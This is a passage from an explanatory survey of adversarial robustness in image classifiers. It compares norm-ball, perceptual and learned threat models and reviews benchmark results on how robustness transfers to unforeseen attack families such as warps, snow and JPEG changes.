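Three norm balls are fairly similar sets, and training against several sets at once can reduce accuracy more when they differ more. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the maximum method to train a CIFAR10 model on L-infinity changes, L2 changes, small spatial warps and recolouring. The model was less accurate than models trained against each attack alone: 25.7% rather than 49.0% on L-infinity, 30.5% rather than 47.8% on L2, and 40.0% rather than 53.9% on warps. On recolouring, its accuracy was barely lower. Against all four attacks together it scored 21.4%, while no model trained against a single attack exceeded 4.6%.

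### What a union leaves out

A union of threat models covers only the changes that at least one of its members covers. Suppose a haze shifts every number in a CIFAR10 image by 0.05, about what the thinnest fog did to the dark pixel in the stop sign photograph. The image has 3,072 numbers, so the change has an L-infinity size of 0.05, an L2 size of about 2.8 and an L1 size of about 154. Maini and colleagues used radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, so the haze falls outside all three balls.

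A union also leaves out combinations of its members. The union of a fog family and a mud family contains foggy images and muddy images, but no photograph taken in fog through a muddy lens. To include that photograph, a designer has to compose the two functions, applying the second to the output of the first. Composition multiplies the number of possibilities the attack must search, whereas a union only adds them.

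Maini and colleagues write that there is "no principled reason" to expect their defences to work outside the sets they trained on, but they did run two exploratory tests. In one, they removed the L2 ball from the MNIST training and measured accuracy against a gradient attack in that ball. It fell by only 2 points. This is less surprising than it looks, because a model that withstands the other two balls already withstands most of the L2 ball if it is roughly linear near the image. Let $w$ be the weights of a linear classifier and $m$ the margin by which it gets an image right. Resisting L-infinity changes of 0.3 requires $0.3\,\|w\|_1 \leq m$, and resisting L1 changes of 10 requires $10\,\|w\|_\infty \leq m$. Then

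$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\leq\; \|w\|_1 \|w\|_\infty \;\leq\; \frac{m^2}{3},$$

so the classifier also resists every L2 change up to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, when the omitted ball had a radius of 2.0. The gap in the list was a small one.

The other test used CIFAR-10-C, which applies synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur and compression to CIFAR-10 images. A model without adversarial training got 66.0% right, the combined model got 74.2%, and the model trained on the L2 ball alone got 82.7%. Adding two more balls therefore made the model worse on changes that none of the three was meant to represent, so widening the set does not guarantee better results on changes outside it.

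### Measuring change as people see it

A change that nobody can see cannot alter the correct label, so the set of all invisible changes to an image preserves labels, unlike a large norm ball. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on this set instead of a list of attacks. Since no formula gives the true perceptual distance between two images, they approximated it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018.

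LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network processes the two images. Each layer $l$ of the network outputs a grid of width $w_l$ and height $h_l$, with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. The method scales each of these lists to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$, divides by the square root of the grid's area so that large layers do not dominate, and strings all the layers together:

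$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The perturbation set contains every image $x'$ with $d(x, x') \leq \epsilon$. This is a ball whose distance is computed from the network's activations instead of from pixels. Equally visible changes have very different pixel distances. Shifting a picture slightly sideways changes many pixels by a lot, so an L2 ball large enough to include the shift would also include heavy noise. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS distances were similar for warps, recolourings and noise of similar visibility, so one moderate radius can include all of them.

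Searching this set is harder than searching a norm ball, since checking whether an image lies inside requires running a network. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \;\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's score for the best wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the set and proportional to the excess distance outside it. The attack adds a little noise to the image and then climbs the gradient, scaling each step to a chosen LPIPS length. The first round uses $\lambda = 0.01$. If the result lies outside the set, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 and climbs again, for up to five rounds in total. A final step moves the image back inside the set if necessary.

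Perceptual adversarial training uses this set as $S(x)$ in the usual training problem. For each batch, it attacks the images that the model already classifies correctly, using an attack that needs less compute and raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 during a single optimization run. It then trains the model on the results. The network that defines the distance can be fixed, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or it can be the model being trained, in which case the set changes as the model learns.

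The attack that takes less compute omits the final step, so some training images lie outside the stated set. On CIFAR10, a model trained without that step at a stated radius of 0.5 scored 21.9% against four attacks together. Adding the step at the same radius lowered the score to 5.8%, close to the 4.9% from training without it at a radius of 0.4. Much of the method's advantage therefore came from training on a larger set than the stated one.

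### Five attacks, one training set

The main test used ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, and five attacks: L-infinity and L2 changes, changes to the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, spatial warps, and recolouring. The table shows accuracies in per cent from Laidlaw and colleagues, with the Lagrangian attack in the last column. The perceptual model is the version that measures distance with its own activations.

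| Training | Unchanged images | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | All five | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

A model with ordinary training classified 89.1% of the unchanged images correctly, but only 2.4% under the recolouring attack and none under the other four. The perceptual model was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it classified 32.5% of images correctly under all of them, compared with 12.3% for the L2 model and 0.5% for the L-infinity model. It was more accurate than the L2 model against warps and recolouring, but slightly less accurate against the other three attacks.

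Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as generalization to unforeseen attacks. It is at least as much a success of coverage, because they designed the perceptual set to contain nearly all small pixel changes and warps, so it already included the kinds of change the test attacks made. Some attacks were larger than the set allowed, however. In the CIFAR10 tests, the average attack had an LPIPS distance 76% greater than the training attacks for the model that used its own activations, and 13% greater for a model trained with AlexNet's distance and a larger radius. The AlexNet version, with its smaller gap, scored 27.8% against all the attacks together, compared with 21.9% for the other model.

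The last column of the table shows that the perceptual model's accuracy was only 2.4% against the Lagrangian attack, which searches a perceptual ball directly. The attack measured distance with AlexNet, while the model had trained with its own activations. When the attack also used the model's activations, with the radius halved because distances measured this way are about half as large, accuracy was at worst 39.6%. Two networks can thus define very different perceptual balls, so a threat model that allows "all changes within a perceptual distance of 0.5" is incomplete unless it specifies the network that measures the distance.

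### Invisible changes and natural ones

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement. Online workers saw an original photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then an altered version, in random order, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of perturbation: the five attacks, the Lagrangian attack and a second perceptual attack based on projected gradient descent. Each came in three sizes, and the workers made about 14,000 judgements. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline for guessing. Across attacks, the mean LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated strongly ($r = 0.94$) with the share of pairs that people called different.

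This strongly supports the distance as an average measure, but an adversary picks individual images. At the medium size, which the ImageNet-100 table uses, people noticed 11% of L-infinity changes and 42% of recolourings. The two perceptual attacks had the same AlexNet limit of 0.5, yet people noticed 9% of the changes from the gradient version and 27% of those from the Lagrangian version. Part of this difference may arise because the Lagrangian attack uses more of the permitted distance. A harder search may also find images whose visible change LPIPS underestimates, since LPIPS is itself a neural network and may be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

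A perfect perceptual distance would not help much with natural variation either, because a set limited to invisible changes would still exclude most of it. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their threat model from an unrestricted one, which includes any image that people and the classifier label differently. They place adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that leave the true class unchanged, in the unrestricted model and outside their own. The same reasoning excludes most of what happens to a stop sign. Fog that raises a dark pixel from 0.10 to 0.39 is visible, as are snow, dusk and mud, but people can still read the sign.

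Their own results on synthetic corruptions fit this account. They divided the rise in a model's error when images are corrupted by the corresponding rise for AlexNet, so a lower ratio is better. On the ImageNet-100 version of the corruption benchmark, perceptual training lowered this ratio from 0.85 to 0.39 for noise but raised it from 0.56 to 0.60 for weather, compared with ordinary training. The ratio also doesn't reflect the perceptual model's higher error on clean images. On the small photographs of CIFAR10, however, perceptual training lowered the weather ratio from 1.03 to about 0.90.

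A designer could enlarge the radius until the set includes fog. But perceptual distance measures how different two images look, regardless of whether the difference matters. A ball large enough to include dense fog may also include a sign with a few letters changed, so the set would no longer guarantee that images keep their labels, which was what made it attractive.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

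Another approach is to collect examples of natural variation and fit a generator to them. Wong and Kolter start from pairs $(x, \tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is a changed version of $x$, and train a function $g$ that turns an image and a short code $z$ into a changed image. The learned set is

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \leq \epsilon \,\}$$

Their test for such a set is their condition of coverage with a tolerance, which they call the necessary subset property.

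Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses the original and changed images into a code, a decoder rebuilds the changed image from the code and the original, and a third network predicts from the original alone which codes are likely. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes codes far from the predicted ones. Wong and Kolter proved that if training does well on both counts, a code of bounded size reproduces the changed image with bounded error, and that the error bound shrinks to zero at the theoretical limit of training. They note that real networks of this type may never reach that limit.

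On CIFAR10 they learned a set from 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. The mean error on test pairs was 0.005. If this is a mean squared difference between pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical discrepancy is about 0.07 per value, more than twice the usual L-infinity radius of 0.03. In that case, adding a norm ball of that radius to the learned set would not close the gap between generated and actual images. The average can also hide a few variants that the generator reproduces badly.

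Training nevertheless improved robustness within the learned set. Wong and Kolter tested models at three radii, chosen to include a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of the observed pairs. At the largest radius, a model trained on the worst-case images in the learned set had 55.6% robust accuracy, compared with 17.8% for a model trained directly on the corrupted images. That radius still excludes a quarter of the codes, though other codes inside it may produce similar images.

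They also kept three corruptions out of the training data, one each from the blur, weather and digital groups. An ordinary model got 68.1% of these images right, and the model with the learned set got 89.9% right. Most of this gain did not require the learned set. Training directly on the other corruptions gave 85.0%, and a model trained on an L2 ball gave 82.8% without seeing any corruption. The three held-out corruptions also had close relatives in the training data, so these results provide little evidence about a factor as different as a cracked lens.

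The most natural data in the study were photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material of every region in the picture. When the lighting was chosen adversarially at the largest radius, worst-case training reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs themselves. Under the lighting actually photographed, worst-case training lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 41.7%. The second comparison is more relevant to ordinary use, since no adversary controls the light in most rooms.

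### Learning from unmatched collections

It is easy to photograph the same scene under two different lamps, but hard to photograph it in two kinds of weather. Robey and colleagues avoid the need for such pairs with image-to-image translation, which learns to turn images from one collection into images that look as if they came from another. Given clear and snowy photographs of different places, a translation network separates the content of a scene from its style and learns to add snow to a new scene. The parameter $d$ of the family $A(x, d)$ then selects a particular snowy style, ideally anything from a dusting to a blizzard. The images need no labels at this stage.

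Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points on parts of ImageNet-C, including snow, frost, contrast and brightness. They also composed learned models to handle two changes at once, which a union cannot do, and reused a model learned on one dataset to train classifiers on another. Reuse extends the family to new images but does not add a new factor, so a snow model that works on a new set of road signs still produces only snow. They call the test conditions "out-of-distribution" because the classifier's original training images did not include them, but the designers knew about these conditions and had built the family to represent them.

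### Why a fitted generator keeps the gaps in its data

A generator learns from an error measured on the observed images. If none of those images was taken through a muddy lens, the error doesn't depend on whether the generator can produce the effect of mud. The learned set still contains more than the observed images, because the generator is continuous, so small changes in the code give small changes in the image. Wong and Kolter show a smooth path from fog through defocused blur to coarse pixels. Such paths cover conditions between the known ones, but nothing in the training pushes them towards a condition that nobody recorded.

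The standard check, the necessary subset property, can't detect the problem because it compares generated images with held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs. Suppose mud affects 0.03% of the signs that a fleet reads. In 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the fleet's cameras, the chance that none shows mud is $(1 - 0.0003)^{1000}$, or about 74%. If none does, the generator would pass the test with no error from mud, even though a fleet that reads a million signs a day would meet about 300 muddy ones daily. Collections are also seldom random, because photographers choose which days to work and can't travel when a blizzard closes the roads.

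Learning removes one obstacle to coverage, because the designer can collect examples of a known factor, such as snow, instead of writing equations for it. This is a real advance for common factors that are hard to describe, and the arithmetic of listed and unlisted errors suggests it can remove many failures. A collection helps with factors that nobody thought of only if it is large and broad enough to include them by accident.

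### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Developers train such models on large collections of photographs, which makes accidental coverage more plausible. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes how attackers use them against image classifiers. In DiffAttack, the earliest method it lists, the attacker runs the process backwards to find the noisy code that produces a given photograph, then adjusts that code to raise the classifier's loss, following the gradient back through the denoising steps. One term in the objective disrupts the diffusion model's attention to the original content, and another preserves the structure of the image. Later methods search the codes of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, or attack face recognition by transferring make-up. *NatADiff*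 (2025) also uses diffusion to produce natural adversarial examples.

Searching such a model could in principle find mud, ash or an odd shadow that nobody had listed in advance. The set of reachable images still depends on the training photographs, so it excludes a sign design introduced next year, and rare conditions may take a long search to find. Training on the worst images would also take a lot of computation. If generating one image takes 20 denoising steps and the attack makes 10 adjustments, each training example requires 200 passes through a large network, plus the gradient calculations.

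Labels also become less certain. Unlike a fog formula, a diffusion model can redraw any part of the picture, so an attack that seeks any answer other than "stop sign" can succeed by turning the stop sign into a different sign. Someone then has to check whether the classifier made a mistake or correctly identified the new sign.

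## Experiments on transfer between families of perturbation

Neither written nor learned sets contain all natural variation, so it matters how worst-case training affects robustness to changes outside its set. Cross-family transfer is a gain in robustness to one family of perturbations from training on another. Researchers measure it by training a model on one family and testing it with an unforeseen attack, which comes from a family not used in training. The main experiments use synthetic changes for both training and testing. There is usually some transfer, but the model is much less robust than if it had been trained directly on the second family. In a few cases, training on one family has made models less robust to the others.

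### Five families on one grid

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet-100. They used five families of perturbation: L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls, changes to JPEG frequency components, and elastic warps, which shift every pixel, smoothing the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each family had six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. They ran every attack against every trained network and compared the accuracies in a grid.

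Each attack had to make the network give one particular wrong answer, drawn at random from the 99 wrong classes. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be if any wrong answer had counted as a success.

The clearest failure of transfer came from training on strong warps. When the displacement limit in training was 4 pixels or more, networks generally became more accurate on warps of that strength but less accurate on all the other attacks. Adding strong warps to a threat model may therefore reduce robustness to other perturbations. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found the worst warps, even with 100 steps per image in the tests, so the networks may be less robust to warps than they appear. This doubt does not affect the drop in accuracy on the other families.

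Training on L2 changes transferred better than training on L-infinity changes. The L2 networks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks but more accurate against everything else. This was true at every size for which L-infinity training helped at all, so the result does not depend on how one matches an L2 size to an L-infinity size.

### How the size of a change creates or hides transfer

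Testing at a single perturbation size can be very misleading about transfer. If the test warps are tiny, most networks classify the warped images about as well as the originals, so a network trained on L2 changes appears to have become robust to warps. If the warps are so large that even a network trained on warps fails, the test would miss any transfer.

The 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by the same team, gives an example of the first problem. A network trained on L2 changes seemed to withstand small warps, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness had not transferred. In their earlier paper, Kang and colleagues deliberately produced a misleading comparison by cutting the full grid down to ranges of unequal strength, which made the L1 and warp attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

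To avoid this, the team tested each family over a range of sizes. The range starts where a network trained on that family is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on unchanged images. It ends where the attack greatly reduces the accuracy of such a network or where the images begin to confuse people. The 2019 benchmark, called ImageNet-UA, turns the results into a score for each attack $A$, the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness or UAR:

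$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained on $A$. A score of 100 means that the model does as well against $A$ as the best networks trained on it.

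Suppose, using invented numbers, that specialists reach 85, 83, 78, 70, 55 and 35% at the six sizes, and a model trained on another family reaches 84, 78, 60, 25, 5 and 0%. The model's UAR is $100 \times 252/406$, or 62. Using only the three smallest sizes would give 90, which looks like nearly complete transfer, and using only the three largest would give 19.

### What norm-ball training does for other families

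ImageNet-UA scores a model by its mUAR, the mean of its UAR on six attacks: L1 changes, warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which overlays the picture with patches of stripes. The team asked developers not to train on any of the six. The table gives some results from the 2019 benchmark, with sizes based on pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Training | Largest size in training | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | UAR against L-infinity | mUAR |
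|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity | 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 | 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on L2 changes raised the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. This is substantial transfer, because the network had seen none of the six attacks and still reached about half of what specialists achieve. It improved a good deal against warps, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small pixel changes. Fog was the only attack against which it improved little, so norm-ball training may not prepare a car well for driving in fog.

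Stronger L-infinity training helped up to a point and then did harm. Increasing the perturbation size used in training from 4 to 16 raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. At size 32, the mUAR fell to 31.8. A developer who measured only L-infinity robustness would have chosen the network trained at size 16 over the one trained at size 4, without knowing that it was worse against other attacks.

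Training on both balls at once took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the mUAR by only 0.2, to 50.9. None of the networks trained on both L-infinity changes and warps scored as high against warps as a network trained on moderate warps alone.

In 2023, Maximilian Kaufmann and a larger team published a new version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with nineteen attacks. Eight of these make up the main score, called UA2, which is the model's average accuracy under them at one medium size:

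$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, M)$$

Four of the eight are familiar: JPEG changes, warps, snow and Gabor noise. The new ones are "wood", which overlays rings like those in timber; "glitch", which shifts the colours within horizontal bands; "kaleidoscope", which adds coloured polygons; and "pixel", which makes parts of the picture blocky. Fog is no longer in the main score. UA2 does not divide by the accuracy of specialists, and its main tests use the full ImageNet instead of 100 classes, so a UA2 of 14% cannot be compared with an mUAR of 51.

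The team checked that the attacks left the images recognizable. People picked the correct label for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the unchanged ones. Their accuracy was lowest on Glitch, at 80.2%. The next table gives accuracies, in per cent, from Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 | Vision transformer, L-infinity | DINOv2, no adversarial training |
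|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Warp | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 29.9 |
| All eight (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |

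L2 training raised the UA2 of ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 13.9%, and L-infinity training raised it to 10.0%, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline. But the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averages 10.2% and the L-infinity network 10.4%. Transfer was also uneven across attacks, since both kinds of training helped considerably against wood and snow but left accuracy against kaleidoscope below 1%.

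### Whether better norm-ball robustness predicts better transfer

Finding out whether progress on norm balls generally brings progress on other families requires testing many networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a trend across 706 models in *OODRobustBench*. Of these, 396 were trained on L-infinity changes to CIFAR10 images, 239 on L2 changes to the same images, and 56 on L-infinity changes to ImageNet photographs.

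Li and colleagues tested the models with six unforeseen attacks: a larger ball in the norm used for training, a ball in a different norm, small warps, recolouring, and the two perceptual attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues. Average accuracy under these six was lower than accuracy under the attack used in training, by 18 percentage points for the CIFAR10 L-infinity models, 42 for the CIFAR10 L2 models and 22 for the ImageNet models.

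The steep fall for the L2 models is partly due to the sizes of change chosen for training and testing. The models were trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5, and one of the test attacks allowed L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Changing every number in a CIFAR10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the training limit, so the test measures robustness to a larger change as well as to a different kind of change.

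For each attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's unforeseen robustness from its robustness to the training attack. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. For predictions from one norm ball to another, $R^2$ was above 0.7 in every group of models. Norm-ball robustness was also a good predictor of robustness to recolouring. But among the CIFAR10 L-infinity models, $R^2$ was close to 0 for warps and the Lagrangian perceptual attack, so a model's robustness to L-infinity changes barely predicted its robustness to either.

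They then extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to its training attack. Its predicted average accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks is

$$\text{slope} \times 100 + \text{intercept},$$

which comes to 52% for the CIFAR10 L-infinity models, 35% for the CIFAR10 L2 models and 52% for the ImageNet models. Li and colleagues call this an upper limit for existing methods and conclude that further work along the same lines is unlikely to produce high robustness to unforeseen attacks.

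The direction of this conclusion is plausible, but models can exceed the predicted ceilings. The best CIFAR10 L2 model in the paper's results had 85.0% accuracy under its training attack and 36.7% under the unforeseen ones, above the 35% predicted for a perfect model. A line fitted to widely scattered points gives a poor estimate of what the best models can do.

Some training methods also did far better than the trend. A network trained with hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training from 2020, ranked only 70th among the CIFAR10 L-infinity models under the training attack, with 53.8%, but scored 46.2% under the unforeseen attacks. The model ranked first under the training attack scored 70.7% there and 35.8% under the unforeseen attacks. Adaptive smoothing combined high robustness to the training attack with unusually good transfer, coming second under the training attack with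 69.5% and scoring 46.7% under the unforeseen attacks. Making networks larger, by contrast, raised robustness to the training attack much more than robustness to the others, so larger networks fell further below the trend.

### Methods designed for unforeseen attacks

Training on a perceptual ball is one attempt to improve transfer directly. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for this method. They compare it in the main text with 22.6% for the best norm-ball training, but a table in their appendix lists an L2-trained network at 25.0%, only 1.2 points below the perceptual ball. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

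Their result for training on several norm balls has a similar problem. On CIFAR10, a method that learns to generate noise for such training scored 51.1%. The main text gives 21.4% as the best norm-ball baseline, but the appendix lists an L-infinity network at 39.8%, and another table lists an L2 network at 45.8%. The improvement is therefore 5 to 11 points, depending on the baseline, rather than the 30 implied by the main text. Ordinary norm-ball training did about as well as the special method, reaching 51.2% and 51.5%, when the same type of network was trained on a thousand times as many images, produced by a diffusion model.

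Perceptual training looks much more effective in Li and colleagues' tests. One version averaged 48.4% accuracy on the four attacks that do not use norm balls (warps, recolouring and the two perceptual attacks), compared with 19.1% for a network trained on L-infinity changes. But the perceptual attacks search the kind of set the model had trained on, and the model was also the larger of the two networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the attacks were no longer unforeseen for such models, and that this makes it hard to compare different types of defence. They list MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, as another test that includes unforeseen attacks.

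A fairer comparison in the same results is between two networks of the same type, one trained on L-infinity changes and the other trained with an added penalty on variation in its features. The penalty raised average accuracy on those four attacks from 19.1% to 24.8% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 83.4% to 72.9%, a large loss for a gain of about 6 points.

Training on a single unusual family did worst. A network trained only on warps averaged 9.5% on the same four attacks, even though warps were one of them. It scored 0.1% against the standard L-infinity attack. This fits the earlier finding that training on strong warps reduces robustness to other attacks.

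### Robustness without adversarial training

Some models withstand unforeseen attacks without adversarial training. DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, had the highest UA2 in the 2023 benchmark, at 27.7%. The best adversarially trained model in the main comparison scored 25.8%. DINOv2 did much better than that model against kaleidoscope (46.2% versus 8.1%) but much worse against JPEG changes (14.3% versus 52.6%).

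DINOv2's UA2 score may be too high. The model kept 15.3% accuracy under an L-infinity attack that used projected gradient descent, but a stronger combination of attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test suite, reduced this to 0.0%. The same combination lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks behind UA2 also rely on projected gradient descent, so stronger versions might find many more errors in DINOv2. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using AutoAttack for comparison in future work.

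Other models also provide evidence of robustness without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, an image network that first learns from unlabelled pictures, scored 19.1% with 198 million weights, compared with 10.6% for its predecessor of the same size. A version pretrained on more images scored 19.2% but failed on every image under the standard L-infinity attack. A model can therefore have some robustness outside the norm ball without being robust inside it. These scores describe models from 2023 and earlier, and may not hold for later ones.

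Training on randomly edited images can also help. AugMix blends several random edits of each training image, and in the 2019 benchmark it raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's UAR rose from 24.9 to 38.8 against warps, from 15.8 to 28.6 against fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but stayed at 1.8 against JPEG changes. L2 training did little against fog, so the two methods seem to protect against partly different families.

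This suggests combining them, and a 2023 experiment supports the idea. On CIFAR10, L-infinity training alone gave a UA2 of 37.3%. Adding PixMix, which blends patterned pictures into the training images, raised UA2 to 45.1% and accuracy on unchanged images from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone had given a UA2 of 15.0%, though with a smaller network. This result is especially useful to a designer because few results on transfer come without a loss of accuracy on unchanged images.

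### Random changes and worst-case changes

All the scores so far come from attacks that search for errors. Weather and wear are not chosen to cause errors, so it also matters how models handle random members of the same families. Searched and random perturbations can differ greatly. In the 2019 benchmark, the search made snowflakes fainter, but this light snow still exposed more weaknesses than heavy snow placed at random.

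Kaufmann and colleagues ran the eight attacks behind UA2 without the search, which leaves random versions of the changes. This reversed the ranking of the models:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Accuracy under random changes (%) | Accuracy under worst-case changes (UA2, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| L2 changes | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L-infinity changes | 40.6 | 10.0 |

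Adversarial training made the network at least 12 points less accurate under random changes because it also made the network less accurate on unchanged images. The adversarially trained L2 network classified 56.1% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, so it lost a smaller share of its accuracy under the random changes. But a driver is affected by the total number of misread signs, and by that measure the ordinary network was better.

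Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, studied transfer in both directions between random and adversarial changes. Their "natural" perturbations are synthetic edits: elastic distortion, a large dot that hides part of the picture, Gaussian noise, wavy distortion, reduced colour saturation and blur. They adjusted the strength of each perturbation, and of an L-infinity attack, until it lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by 10 percentage points. They then retrained networks on each type of change, together with unchanged images, and tested them on the others. They ran 320 experiments on five datasets, including birds, cars and CIFAR10.

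Adversarial training made the networks worse on the random changes. In some cases the loss doubled, for example when a dot covered part of a bird. Part of the decline again reflects a drop in accuracy on unchanged images on four of the five datasets.

Training on random changes did transfer to the adversarial attack. On the bird and car datasets it eliminated the 10-point loss, and on two others it reduced the loss to 2 or 3 points. Elastic distortion, wavy distortion and the dot transferred best overall, although networks trained on them sometimes did poorly on Gaussian noise.

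The first result agrees with what Kaufmann and colleagues later found, but the second needs caution because the attack was very weak. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 10 points, whereas the L-infinity attack in the 2023 benchmark, with a limit of 4/255, reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.0%. The experiments therefore show that training on random distortions can protect against slight adversarial changes, but they don't establish whether it gives any protection against the stronger attacks in the other studies.

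Gulshad and colleagues note that Laugros and colleagues reached different conclusions in 2019. The earlier study found that adversarial training did not change performance on natural perturbations, and that training on natural perturbations did not help against attacks. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that they matched the strengths of the perturbations, while the earlier study chose its parameters at random. Their matching is fair in one sense, because every change does equal damage to an undefended network. But it pairs a dot that anyone can see with pixel changes that are probably invisible. If they had matched strengths by what people notice, or by what a specially trained network can withstand, they would have compared the same dot with a much stronger attack.

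## Why robustness transfers to some families and not to others

Training on L2 changes helps a network against snow but hardly at all against fog, and training on strong warps can make it worse at everything else. Most explanations for these differences concern features, where a feature is any quantity computed from the input that helps to predict the label, such as the average redness of an image or the presence of eight equal sides. Worst-case training makes a network rely less on features that the listed changes can disturb and more on features that they cannot. Whether this helps against another family depends on how that family affects the features the network still uses.

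### Data in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple model of data in which no classifier can withstand both L-infinity and L1 changes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

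Here $p_0$ is at least 0.5 and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The weak features are nearly useless individually but can be very informative together. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, yet the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

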